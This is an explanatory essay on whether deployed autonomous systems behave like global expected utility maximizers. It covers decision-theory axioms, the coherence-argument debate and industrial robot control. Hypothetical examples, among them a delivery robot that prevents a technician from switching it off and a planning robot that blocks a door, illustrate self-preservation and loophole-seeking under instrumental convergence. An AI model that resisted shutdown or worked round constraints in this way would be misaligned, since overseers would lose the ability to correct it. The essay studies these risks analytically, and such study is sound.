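# Do real autonomous systems behave like global expected utility maximizers, and does it matter for risk?

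## What a global expected utility maximizer is

An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average value to it, weighted by their probability. The idea began in economics. Daniel Bernoulli used a version of it in 1738 to explain why a lottery ticket can be worth buying for a rich man but not for a poor one, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in 1944. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) describes how AI researchers adopted it as their model of a rational machine.

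Some well-known arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe rely on an extreme kind of maximizer, a machine with one lasting objective for the whole world, which it pursues over a long horizon by any means available. Such a machine is a global expected utility maximizer, or global maximizer for short. The robots, self-driving cars, game programs and language models now in use may or may not resemble it. Calling them "maximizers" doesn't settle the question, because people use the word for several different things.

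### Expected utility and its axioms

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Write U(o) for the utility of outcome o, and P(o | a) for the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action a. The expected utility of the action is then

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The maximizer takes an action for which this sum is largest.

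The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but burdened with an umbrella has utility 5, being wet has 0, and being dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whether or not it rains, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker would rank the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. A utility function must therefore represent the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, so doubling every utility or adding ten to each changes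 no decision.

Gambles can measure how much more an agent prefers one outcome to another. Suppose a traveler likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least (the cities come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, 2015). If the traveler is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

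This method assumes that the traveler judges lotteries by their expected utility in the first place. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences over lotteries allow that assumption. There are four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A.
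- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

If an agent's preferences meet all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The converse also holds. An agent's preference coherence is the degree to which its choices fit these axioms.

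People violate the axioms fairly often, especially independence. In a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing in each case. Many people choose the one with the larger prize. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, the first preference requires 0.34 × U($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × U($2,500) and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function over sums of money can produce both.

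The axioms do not restrict what an agent wants. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats expected utility maximization as an assumption about how an agent chooses means to its ends, compatible with any ranking of those ends. For example, an agent could satisfy all four axioms and care only about the temperature of one room.

### Computing, fitting and selection

"This robot maximizes expected utility" can mean three things. It can mean that the robot calculates the expected utility of each action and takes the action with the highest. It can mean only that the robot chooses as if it did this, which is called as-if maximization. Or it can mean that a training process that maximizes a score produced the robot's program. A robot that correctly calculates expected utilities from its own estimates, and acts on them, is also an as-if maximizer relative to those estimates.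 No other inference from one meaning to another is safe.

Whether a system computes expected utility depends on its internal mechanism. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but the paper doesn't count it as an optimizer because the cap's designer did the searching. Many engineered systems do meet the definition, though they are usually described in other terms. The planner of an autonomous machine, the part that chooses its next actions or path, often compares candidate plans using a cost function, a formula in which lower scores are better. Minimizing expected cost is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, with utility defined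 as negative cost.

Fitting a utility function is a much weaker property, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem establishes only this. Several philosophers have objected that an agent can be represented with a utility function without having one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same agent can also be represented as failing to maximize expected utility, with beliefs that break the laws of probability. Richard Ngo's essay *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) points out that practically any behavior maximizes some utility function. For the bottle cap, Hubinger and colleagues give a function that equals 1 if the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. Even the choices that broke the independence axiom fit the theory if "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" counts as a worse outcome than plain "nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes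 the resulting worry that, with enough freedom to redescribe the options, no preferences could conflict with the theory. Some philosophers respond by limiting which differences may count as different outcomes. Others accept the result and use the theory to organize an agent's desires, not to judge them.

For a machine, the useful version of the as-if claim fixes the outcomes in advance and then predicts choices in new circumstances. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) suggests such a test for a thermostat. A utility function that peaks at 20 degrees describes a thermostat well while its output controls a heater. If the output is connected to an air conditioner instead, each drop in temperature triggers more cooling. A goal-directed system, which chooses actions because of the outcome they bring about, would change its behavior once the wiring changed.

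Selection concerns a system's history. In reinforcement learning, a training process scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward and adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Levine warns that it is often wrong to conclude that the finished agent pursues reward, especially when it meets conditions unlike those of its training. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy case in which an agent learns to reach the doors of mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for the doors or for the red objects. Both policies (mappings from what a system observes to what it does) earn the maximum reward in training, so we can't distinguish them by their training scores. The agent may also have learned a set of habits instead of searching through plans.

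### What "global" adds

A machine could pass the strictest of these tests by computing expected utilities and acting on them, yet consider only one room and the next minute. The arguments about catastrophe need a machine with a wider scope. *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a formal ideal. At each step, the machine takes everything it has sensed and done so far, considers every sequence of sensations it might have up to the final step N, multiplies the utility of each full sequence by its probability, and picks the action that makes the total largest. With S possible sensations and A possible actions per step, calculating this directly takes roughly N × S^N × A^N operations. With ten of each and only twenty steps, that is about 2 × 10^41 operations. No computer can do this, though Omohundro expects capable systems to approximate it.

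AIXI, a theoretical agent introduced by Marcus Hutter, is the best-known model of this type. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI so that it can assign a utility to every possible history of interaction between the agent and its surroundings. Both models assign utility to the agent's own stream of experience, whereas the kind of global maximizer that matters for catastrophe has an objective about the state of the world.

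A local optimizer, at the other end, finds the best option for a narrow objective, within a fixed set of actions and a short horizon. Naudé borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, where one can always think a decision through before acting, and large worlds, where some problems can't be dealt with until they arise. In 2023 Naudé placed all existing AI systems in small worlds. That placement is less obvious for the agents Levine describes in 2026, which browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. Five questions help to place a given system between the two ends.

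1. Is there one objective or several? One objective can have many ingredients. Omohundro discusses the Israeli missile defense system Iron Dome, where an interception uses two missiles at $50,000 each and some incoming rockets will land harmlessly in a field. Its control software has to weigh expected damage against expected expense on a single scale. A system has several objectives when different parts of it follow different scores and nothing adds the scores up.

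2. What part of the world does the objective cover? A navigation app reroutes drivers around congestion, so it does respond to consequences, but the only consequences it scores are travel times on a road network.

3. Which actions can the system consider? Every maximizer takes the best of some set. *AGI safety from first principles* gives the example of a question-answering system that considers only plans of the form "solve this subproblem, then that one". Such a system could be very intelligent and still never weigh any other kind of plan.

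4. How far ahead does planning reach? The planning horizon is the stretch of future over which a system evaluates the consequences of its actions. It differs from the "time horizon" in news about AI progress, which measures how long a skilled human would need for tasks that an AI completes about half the time. Levine puts that figure at about sixteen hours for software tasks as of May 2026, after a doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. An agent might get through sixteen hours' worth of work by choosing one sensible next step after another.

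5. Does the objective persist across tasks? The computer scientist Stuart Russell has remarked that a dead robot cannot fetch coffee. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, add that staying alive helps such a robot only until the coffee arrives. Their concern is with what they call broadly-scoped goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations.

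Systems can fit this description to different degrees. Ngo's 2020 essay grades agents on six traits, including planning, scale and coherence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality to profile systems including the Go program AlphaGo and Waymo's driverless cars. By autonomy they mean acting without outside direction, which is separate from the breadth of an objective. For example, a car can drive all day without a human driver while its objective covers only the road around it.

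### A delivery robot

Imagine a robot that carries parcels through an office building, where a technician sometimes switches robots off. If the robot prevents its own shutdown, it has a 0.95 chance of delivering today's parcel. If it does not, the chance is 0.60. Give delivery a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. Then

EU(prevent shutdown) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

EU(allow shutdown) = 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.60

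A global maximizer with this objective resists the technician. The whole difference of 0.35 comes from whether the parcel is delivered, since the calculation has no term for survival or for being switched off. Similar arithmetic would favor resistance for many other errands, which is the basis of the claim known as instrumental convergence.

The robot would resist shutdown even if it were not a perfect maximizer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) models a bounded agent as one that reliably rules out an option only when another beats it by more than some margin. With a margin of 0.1, the robot might choose either of two corridors of similar length, but it would still resist shutdown. Changing its objective has more effect. If interfering with the technician carries a penalty of 0.4, the expected utility of resisting falls to 0.55, below the 0.60 for complying. But with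 a global maximizer, the penalty has to cover every form of interference, including those its designers never thought of. Ngo and colleagues discuss this as the nearest unblocked strategy problem, in which strong optimization tends to find whatever loophole a constraint leaves open.

The same robot could instead use an ordinary motion planner. Several times a second, the planner compares a few hundred combinations of steering angle and speed, predicts where each would put the robot over the next five seconds, and picks the one with the best expected score, where delay and collisions lower the score. This planner also maximizes by the same formula, but its model of the building contains walls, moving obstacles and a route, and no off switch. Preventing shutdown is not among the options it compares, so the robot stops when the technician presses the switch.

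| | Global maximizer | Steering-and-speed planner |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | One: parcels delivered | One: a combined cost of delay and collisions |
| Part of the world covered | Anything that affects deliveries, including the technician | The floor around the robot |
| Actions considered | Anything the robot can do | Steering angle and speed |
| Planning horizon | As long as there are parcels | Five seconds |
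| Persistence | Carries over from parcel to parcel | Ends with the route |

Both robots maximize, but they differ in scope. Limiting a robot to a few actions is not a complete safeguard. Suppose an engineer extends the planner's horizon, adds a prediction that robots passing close to the technician tend to get switched off, and heavily penalizes undelivered parcels. The planner still controls only steering and speed, but it may now steer a wide circle around the technician because its model connects those actions to being switched off.

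Training could produce the same detour without a planner. Suppose the robot learns by trial and error, with a reward for each delivery, and on some early runs it happens to roll away from the technician and so delivers more parcels. Training will strengthen that habit. The finished policy avoids technicians without computing expected utilities, but its routes would look much like those of the planner with the extended model. To tell the two apart, one would have to change the circumstances, for instance by sending in a technician who recharges robots instead of switching them off.

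## Theoretical arguments that capable agents must maximize expected utility

Engineers can build robots that don't maximize expected utility, but several theorists have argued that any sufficiently capable machine will maximize it, because every other kind of agent wastes things it values. If they are right, today's designs are a poor guide to future ones.

### Pressure on designers

Omohundro made this prediction from the designer's point of view, using Iron Dome as an example. Its control software has to balance expected damage against the $100,000 cost of each interception. A goal such as "prevent incoming missiles from causing harm" is not specific enough, since interceptions sometimes fail and the software has to ignore some rockets when many arrive together.

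Suppose the software mistakenly weighed damage against money differently in two regions. In the north it spends $100,000 to prevent an expected $80,000 of damage, and in the south it refuses to spend $100,000 to prevent an expected $300,000. If it made the southern interception instead of the northern one, it would spend the same amount and prevent an expected $220,000 more damage. Applying a single utility function everywhere removes this kind of waste. Omohundro argues that an agent whose choices fit no utility function must sometimes behave inconsistently, and that the designers of important systems will therefore have strong reasons to build expected utility maximizers.

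He doesn't expect them to succeed exactly, because the full calculation requires too much computation. He predicts that as computing power grows, designs will progress from fixed responses to learning, then to deliberation and self-improvement, coming closer to full rationality. He also predicts that weaker systems will try to gain resources until they can act on their motivations.

In this example, the designers have an incentive to remove waste by making the software's trade-offs among rockets, interceptors and damage consistent, but no incentive to make it optimize for anything else. An Iron Dome controller with perfectly consistent trade-offs would still be a local optimizer. The prediction about resources also assumes that the system can represent and influence the world beyond its task.

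### The coherence argument

A more general argument applies to any agent, whoever designed it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs it from the writings of Omohundro and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on catastrophic risk from AI. It has four steps:

1. If an agent's preferences violate any of the four axioms, someone could offer it a series of trades that guarantees it a loss.
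2. A highly capable AI will not accept a series of trades like that.
3. Its preferences will therefore satisfy the axioms, and by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem it will act as if it maximizes expected utility.
4. Knowing this, we can make useful predictions about what the AI will do.

People who expect a catastrophe predict, as the last step, that the AI will gather resources and resist shutdown. The whole chain of reasoning is usually called the coherence argument.

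A money pump is a series of trades that guarantees a loss. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. It starts with an apple and $10. It pays $1 to swap the apple for a banana, $1 to swap the banana for a carrot, and $1 to swap the carrot for an apple. It now has an apple and $7. Its preferences haven't changed, so it will make the same trades again if offered them. No utility function over fruit fits these preferences, because the apple would need a higher utility than the carrot, the carrot a higher utility than the banana, and the banana a higher utility than the apple.

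This pump works only against preferences that run in a circle, and the axioms require more than avoiding circles. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but Bales points out that nobody has a true one for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same amount to avoid a 1% risk or any smaller one. That may be a bad bargain, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so its loss is never guaranteed.

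Bales describes an AI that treats suffering as bad in proportion to the number of people who suffer, so that the suffering of infinitely many people is infinitely bad. If a swindler promised it an infinite benefit for £100, the AI might refuse, because the swindler is probably lying and the £100 could do more good elsewhere. Refusing would violate continuity, but Bales thinks theorists can handle this, either by using existing models of rational choice that omit continuity or by keeping it as a simplifying assumption.

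### Behavior without goals

A more damaging objection concerns the predictions in the last step. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, extends to every possible agent the kind of utility function that made a bottle cap count as a maximizer. After a history h, the action a has the utility

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy would choose a after h, and 0 otherwise.

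A robot that constantly twitches maximizes expected utility under a utility function that gives it 1 for each step it spends twitching and 0 otherwise. A similar function can be written for an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with the letter A. Neither agent gathers resources or resists shutdown, and neither is vulnerable to money pumps. If such agents are harmless, we can't infer that an agent is dangerous just because it maximizes expected utility.

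Shah also explains why von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rules out so little behavior. Most of its axioms concern lotteries, so they can't be tested by watching an agent bring about one history of the world with no probabilities involved. An observer can check only whether the agent's ranking of histories is consistent, and can always construct a consistent ranking by putting the history that happened at the top.

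Some defenders of the coherence argument accept all this but reply that Shah refuted a different claim from theirs. They meant that an agent that is already goal-directed will be an expected utility maximizer, so a robot with no goals is not a counterexample. They add that training rules out most of the strange cases. If a training process grades agents on later outcomes, an agent that runs in circles gets low grades, even if its utility function favors running in circles.

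Shah accepts both points. He agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, and he expects that a machine with an explicit utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function simple enough to write down tends to describe a goal. But these are claims about what people build and how they train it. Someone who worries about goal-directed machines has to argue from facts of that kind, and the axioms can't replace them. Shah is right about the logic, and anyone who gives the reply about training concedes this, because the reply adds the premise that the axioms lack.

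### Incoherence as a source of pressure

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, thinks Shah's objection proves less than people suppose. Even if the axioms don't exclude any behavior, they could still make some behaviors more likely than others. And fitting a utility function to an agent's behavior doesn't show that the agent is coherent by its own preferences.

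She illustrates this with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying a quiet moment. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. From outside, the cars look the same, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

A machine could contain a similar conflict. In Grace's example, a shopping assistant offers $5 a week for a gym membership, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for a membership with extra classes it can't attend, when the ordinary one was $5. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it has separate preferences for a membership, for a better membership and for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison,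 it has a reason to change by its own standards. Its makers have a similar reason to fix it, and a rival assistant that doesn't waste money may replace it.

Grace expects such repairs to make agents more goal-directed on average. If an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, a repair is more likely to give it a fixed price of about twelve than a desire for one peculiar sequence of purchases. The repaired agent resembles the old one but wastes less, just as a company would get more done under any one chief executive than under a new one with different plans every week.

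She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. Humans still fall for Allais's puzzle after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes only that systems that already have some minimal goal-directedness face a non-zero pressure toward coherence, and arguably toward goal-directedness.

The pressure also works only if the agent, its maker or the market notices the waste and can correct it. A policy made up of trained habits may contain nothing we could call a preference, in which case only outside pressure applies. Grace's argument is also more about whether an agent's preferences are consistent than about how much of the world they cover. Once repaired, the shopping assistant buys the $5 membership, but the repair gives it no new reason to pursue goals outside the gym.

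### Incomplete preferences

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, describes a third possibility, a preferential gap, which can be easy to overlook because an agent that faces two options has to take one anyway. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose the egg. More likely, she would still have no preference, even though she certainly prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg without one.

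No utility function represents these preferences. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, the album would have the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, so the dollar would be worth nothing to her. *Why Not Subagents?* gives a version in which someone prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either.

An agent with a gap like this seems open to a money pump. It starts with the egg and a dollar. Someone offers it the album in exchange for both, and it may accept because it has no preference. Someone then offers it the egg in exchange for the album, and it may accept again, which would leave it with the egg but without the dollar.

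The circular trader paid because it preferred each new fruit to the last, whereas the preferences of the agent with the gap allowed its trades but didn't require them. Thornley describes a rule that prevents this agent's loss, which is never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows the rule can swap the egg and the dollar for the album, but won't then accept the egg alone, because it has already given up the egg with a dollar. Thornley argues that the rule defeats every money pump that targets incomplete preferences and never makes the agent act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can work backward from later choices to earlier ones. An agent that doesn't know which trades are coming may still lose its dollar, but its ignorance and its preferences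 explain that loss equally well.

Thornley's title refers to the theorems that writers on AI risk have cited. The coherence argument needs a theorem showing that any agent that isn't an expected utility maximizer is liable to follow dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Dominated strategies don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem or in a related theorem by Savage. They do appear in the complete class theorem, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and independence assume completeness too, so the other axioms lose much of their support if completeness fails.

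Several readers who commented on Thornley's post called its title plainly wrong, since theorems with conclusions of this kind exist, and said that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness itself. One reader offered a short theorem showing that if an agent puts a price on every possible switch between worlds, and no one can money-pump it, its preferences can't be cyclic. The reader acknowledged that pricing every switch already assumes completeness. Thornley answered that the theorem only rules out cyclic preferences, and doesn't show that the agent must act like an expected utility maximizer. By the end the two agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about what should be called a "coherence theorem".

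A deeper objection is that Thornley's rule, under which an agent refuses anything worse than what it has passed up, will settle more and more of the agent's choices as its history grows. The agent may come to act as if its preferences were complete, an effect called trammelling. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a formal rule for comparing whole plans and derives conditions under which agents with incomplete preferences avoid foreseeable losses. One reader of Petersen's post replied that this only moves the trammelling to the first moment, when the agent picks its plan. Others argue that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, a designer could build an equally capable and often simpler one with complete preferences. If so, complete preferences would be more likely in practice, though not necessary for capability.

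Many philosophers had given up completeness as a requirement of rationality before AI entered the debate. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rational agents need only avoid preference cycles that contain at least one strict preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that many decision theorists require only that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without contradicting itself. Bales, however, suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict an AI's behavior, whatever happens inside it.

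Engineers can design systems with complete or incomplete preferences. At least one specification for self-driving cars deliberately leaves some outcomes unranked. Common training methods, however, push toward complete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the people who compare outputs to produce training data generally have to pick a winner, so the data can't record that two outputs were incomparable. Researchers who measure language models' preferences may also define coherence to include completeness, as in *Utility Engineering* (2025).

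### Whether a capable AI would avoid exploitation

Suppose every violation of the axioms did expose an agent to a sure loss. A capable AI might still leave some violations in place, as companies do. Bales imagines a three-person board that decides by majority vote. We can give its members these rankings of three projects:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
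| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A board that votes by majority can have cyclic preferences even when each member's preferences are transitive. For example, Alice and Bob might outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol might outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice might outvote Bob to choose Z over X. Many company boards vote by majority even though companies compete fiercely, presumably because rivals rarely find a way to profit from such cycles, or because voting has other advantages.

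Bales calls this evidence suggestive. It is weaker for AI than for boards, because developers can retrain a model that wastes money, whereas a board's chairman can't retrain its members. Bales bases his main argument on costs and benefits.

Immunity to money pumps has little benefit if no one is trying to run one. An exploiter has to know about the agent's circular preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the goods to trade. Exploiters also have easier methods that perfect adherence to the axioms doesn't protect against, such as lying to the agent, threatening it, or knowing more than it does about the stock market.

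Making the AI satisfy the axioms takes time that developers could instead spend improving its knowledge of finance. It also takes computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a 2022 result by Camara on which utility functions a limited agent can handle. For certain simple classes, an algorithm can find choices that fit the axioms in polynomial time, which means that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. For a large class of others, no such algorithm exists, and the agent must choose between approximately maximizing its utility function and satisfying the axioms. Bales adds that a coarser picture of the world makes the calculation manageable, but the agent then overlooks details that may matter.

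He also considers an AI that builds its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To give the successor transitive preferences, it has to drop one of these. If it replaces the preference for C over A with its opposite, the successor will pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI regards as paying to make things worse. The original AI therefore has a reason not to make its successor's preferences transitive.

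Bales concludes that the disadvantages of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He still accepts a weaker claim, that development will push AI toward approximating an expected utility maximizer, mostly in situations that are common or where exploitation is a serious risk. Levine presents a selection argument for such pressure. An agent that pays for a series of trades that returns it to where it started ends up poorer, so over time competition may favor agents that a utility function describes well. The strength of this effect depends on how often anyone exploits agents in this way.

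### Utility over world states and utility over actions

Whether satisfying all four axioms makes an AI dangerous depends on what its utility function scores. A utility function over world states scores snapshots of the world, so two ways of reaching the same situation count equally. A utility function over histories scores the whole course of events, including the agent's own actions.

Whether the fruit trader made a mistake depends on this choice. If it cares only about the fruit and money it ends up with, it lost $3 for nothing. But Bales notes that its utilities could depend on time, so that it wants a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. In that case, its $3 bought what it wanted. Grace makes the same point with a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. The traveler ends up where they started with less money, but the airline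 hasn't exploited them.

The delivery robot's penalty for interfering with the technician depends on the robot's actions, so two histories that both end with the parcel delivered can have different utilities. A robot that perfectly maximizes expected utility may therefore stay still while the technician switches it off.

Scoring actions isn't enough to make a machine safe, however. Compare Shah's twitching robot with one that plans to perform as many twitches as possible over the next 1,000 steps. A technician is approaching, and there is a 0.5 chance that the robot will be off after this step unless it spends the step blocking the door. Blocking the door costs one twitch and removes the risk. For the planning robot,

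EU(twitch now) = 1 + 0.5 × 999 = 500.5

EU(block the door) = 0 + 999 = 999

so it blocks the door. Shah's robot keeps twitching. Its utility function gives full marks to whatever its policy does, and its policy contains no door-blocking. If the technician switches it off, that is simply how the highest-scoring history ends. Both robots have utility functions about twitching, but only the planner gives something up now to secure more of it later.

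Whether a maximizer has reason to acquire resources or preserve itself also depends on the scope of its objective. Bales describes a utility function that adds 1 for every game of chess won, with no limit on where or when the games take place or how many there are. An agent with that objective would benefit from more computers, more time and its own survival. A program that scores only the legal moves in the current game is also a maximizer, but getting more computers is not one of its options.

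The coherence argument tells us nothing about an agent's behavior if utility can depend on the whole history, because every agent then counts as a maximizer. Restricting utility to world states lets the axioms rule out a good deal of behavior, and the arguments about resources and shutdown then apply much more readily. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI will have a utility function of this kind, and adds that such functions can't capture everything people care about.

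The best reason to expect capable agents to be expected utility maximizers comes from training. Results are often easier to grade than conduct. For example, a trading firm can calculate its profit every evening, while a court may take years to decide whether one of its trades was legal. Developers who grade what is easy to grade will select more strongly for outcomes than for how an agent reaches them. This worry is plausible, and it doesn't depend on any theorem about preferences.

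### What theory can say about real machines

Theory has established that if a machine has a stable objective over outcomes, and it or its makers can find and remove waste, its trade-offs within that objective should become more consistent. Levine describes another result, a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that links competence to knowledge of the world. For example, an agent might have to choose between two medical treatments, where a hidden condition determines which one works. Experimenters vary the probability of the condition, tell the agent about each change, and record the probability at which it switches treatments. If they know how the agent values the results, they can infer from this probability what effects it expects each treatment to have.

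Richens and Everitt generalized this method. They proved that when an agent does nearly as well as possible under a wide range of such changes, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The theorem covers only decisions that don't alter the surrounding conditions, and it assumes the agent's utility function is known. Otherwise the method fails, because many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world produce the same behavior. Levine notes that without further assumptions, behavior alone is not enough to identify both, even in principle.

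Real machines can only approximate the ideal expected utility maximizer, and two approximations of the same ideal can behave very differently. For example, one program might examine every consequence of its actions over the next five seconds, while another might consider a few plans for the next year.

Predictions about power-seeking also depend on an agent's circumstances. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* sees an important truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but argues that the idea predicts more about agents that have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. For an agent without that chance, the best way to reach its goal may have little to do with gaining power.

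Bales suggests that once we know enough about an AI's goals to make its utility function informative, we may learn more from that knowledge than from the mathematics. The axioms don't specify how many objectives a machine has, how much of the world they cover, which actions it considers or how far ahead it plans. For an existing machine, the evidence on those points comes from its code, training and behavior.

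## How industrial robots are built

Factories are a good place to start looking at that evidence because they contain millions of robots, and engineers can usually explain what each part of a robot does. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a guide to the international safety standard for these machines, defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator that moves along three or more axes. It is usually a jointed arm fixed to the floor. According to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics, 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029.

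*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most industrial robots still replay fixed sequences of positions, a method that fails easily when their surroundings change.

### One cell, from camera to motor

Kim and colleagues, who all work for the Korean robot maker Neuromeka, describe a robot cell on the company's electric-motor production line. A two-armed robot picks a motor core off a table, inserts three power cables into holes in the core's circuit board, and solders them. Skilled workers used to do this by hand. The clearance between cable and hole is only 0.3 to 0.6 millimeters.

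Engineers program the predictable parts of such a job by "teaching" the robot. They move the arm to each position, save it, and add actions such as closing the gripper. The robot then replays these steps in order.

Replaying doesn't work for the rest of this job, because the motors lie at random angles and the cables bend, so the team trained small neural networks for those steps. One network takes an image from the camera on the robot's wrist and predicts the movement that would line the gripper up with the motor. The robot makes that movement, takes another image, and repeats until the predicted correction is less than half a centimeter and half a degree. Another network inserts the cables by imitating human demonstrations and estimates the probability that it has finished. Each task needed less than 20 minutes of recorded data.

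A task scheduler puts the steps in order. It is a finite state machine, a program with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. For example, if a sensor under the motor registers too much force, the arm pulls the cable back a few millimeters and tries again.

In a run of 5 hours and 10 minutes, the robot produced 108 motors and completed 322 of 324 insertions correctly. Both failures happened because the software registered success too early. The scheduler's rule was to start the next step once the software registered success, so the robot carried on with a cable that wasn't fully inserted, and a worker found the fault at inspection.

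Within each step, a motion planner turns a start and an end position into a path and a timetable. If there are obstacles, it may search for a path around them and score the candidates by length or smoothness. It also has to decide how fast to go. Suppose a joint has to turn 90 degrees, with a top speed of 180 degrees per second and a maximum acceleration or braking rate of 720 degrees per second squared. The fastest timetable is:

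- accelerate for 0.25 seconds, covering 22.5 degrees
- hold top speed for 0.25 seconds, covering 45 degrees
- brake for 0.25 seconds, covering the last 22.5 degrees

The movement takes 0.75 seconds, and no other timetable within those limits is faster.

A servo loop then keeps the motor on this timetable. Many times a second, it compares the angle the joint should have reached with the angle a sensor measures. In a simple version,

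corrective speed = K × (commanded angle − measured angle)

If the gain K is 20 per second, the controller adds 4 degrees per second to the commanded speed of a joint that lags by 0.2 degrees, and the lag halves about every 35 milliseconds.

The planner is an optimizer in the strict sense, since it can compare candidates and keep the best one, but it compares only different ways of making the same movement. It selects a candidate that takes 0.75 seconds over one that takes 0.9 seconds, and it has no information about whether the factory needs the motor.

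The servo loop doesn't compare candidates. An engineer may have chosen K by minimizing the tracking error plus a penalty for motor effort, but that optimization ended before the robot started work, as with the bottle cap. If a technician reversed the sign of the sensor reading, the loop would push the joint away from its target, so it fails the same test as the thermostat connected to an air conditioner.

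### Safety functions and operating modes

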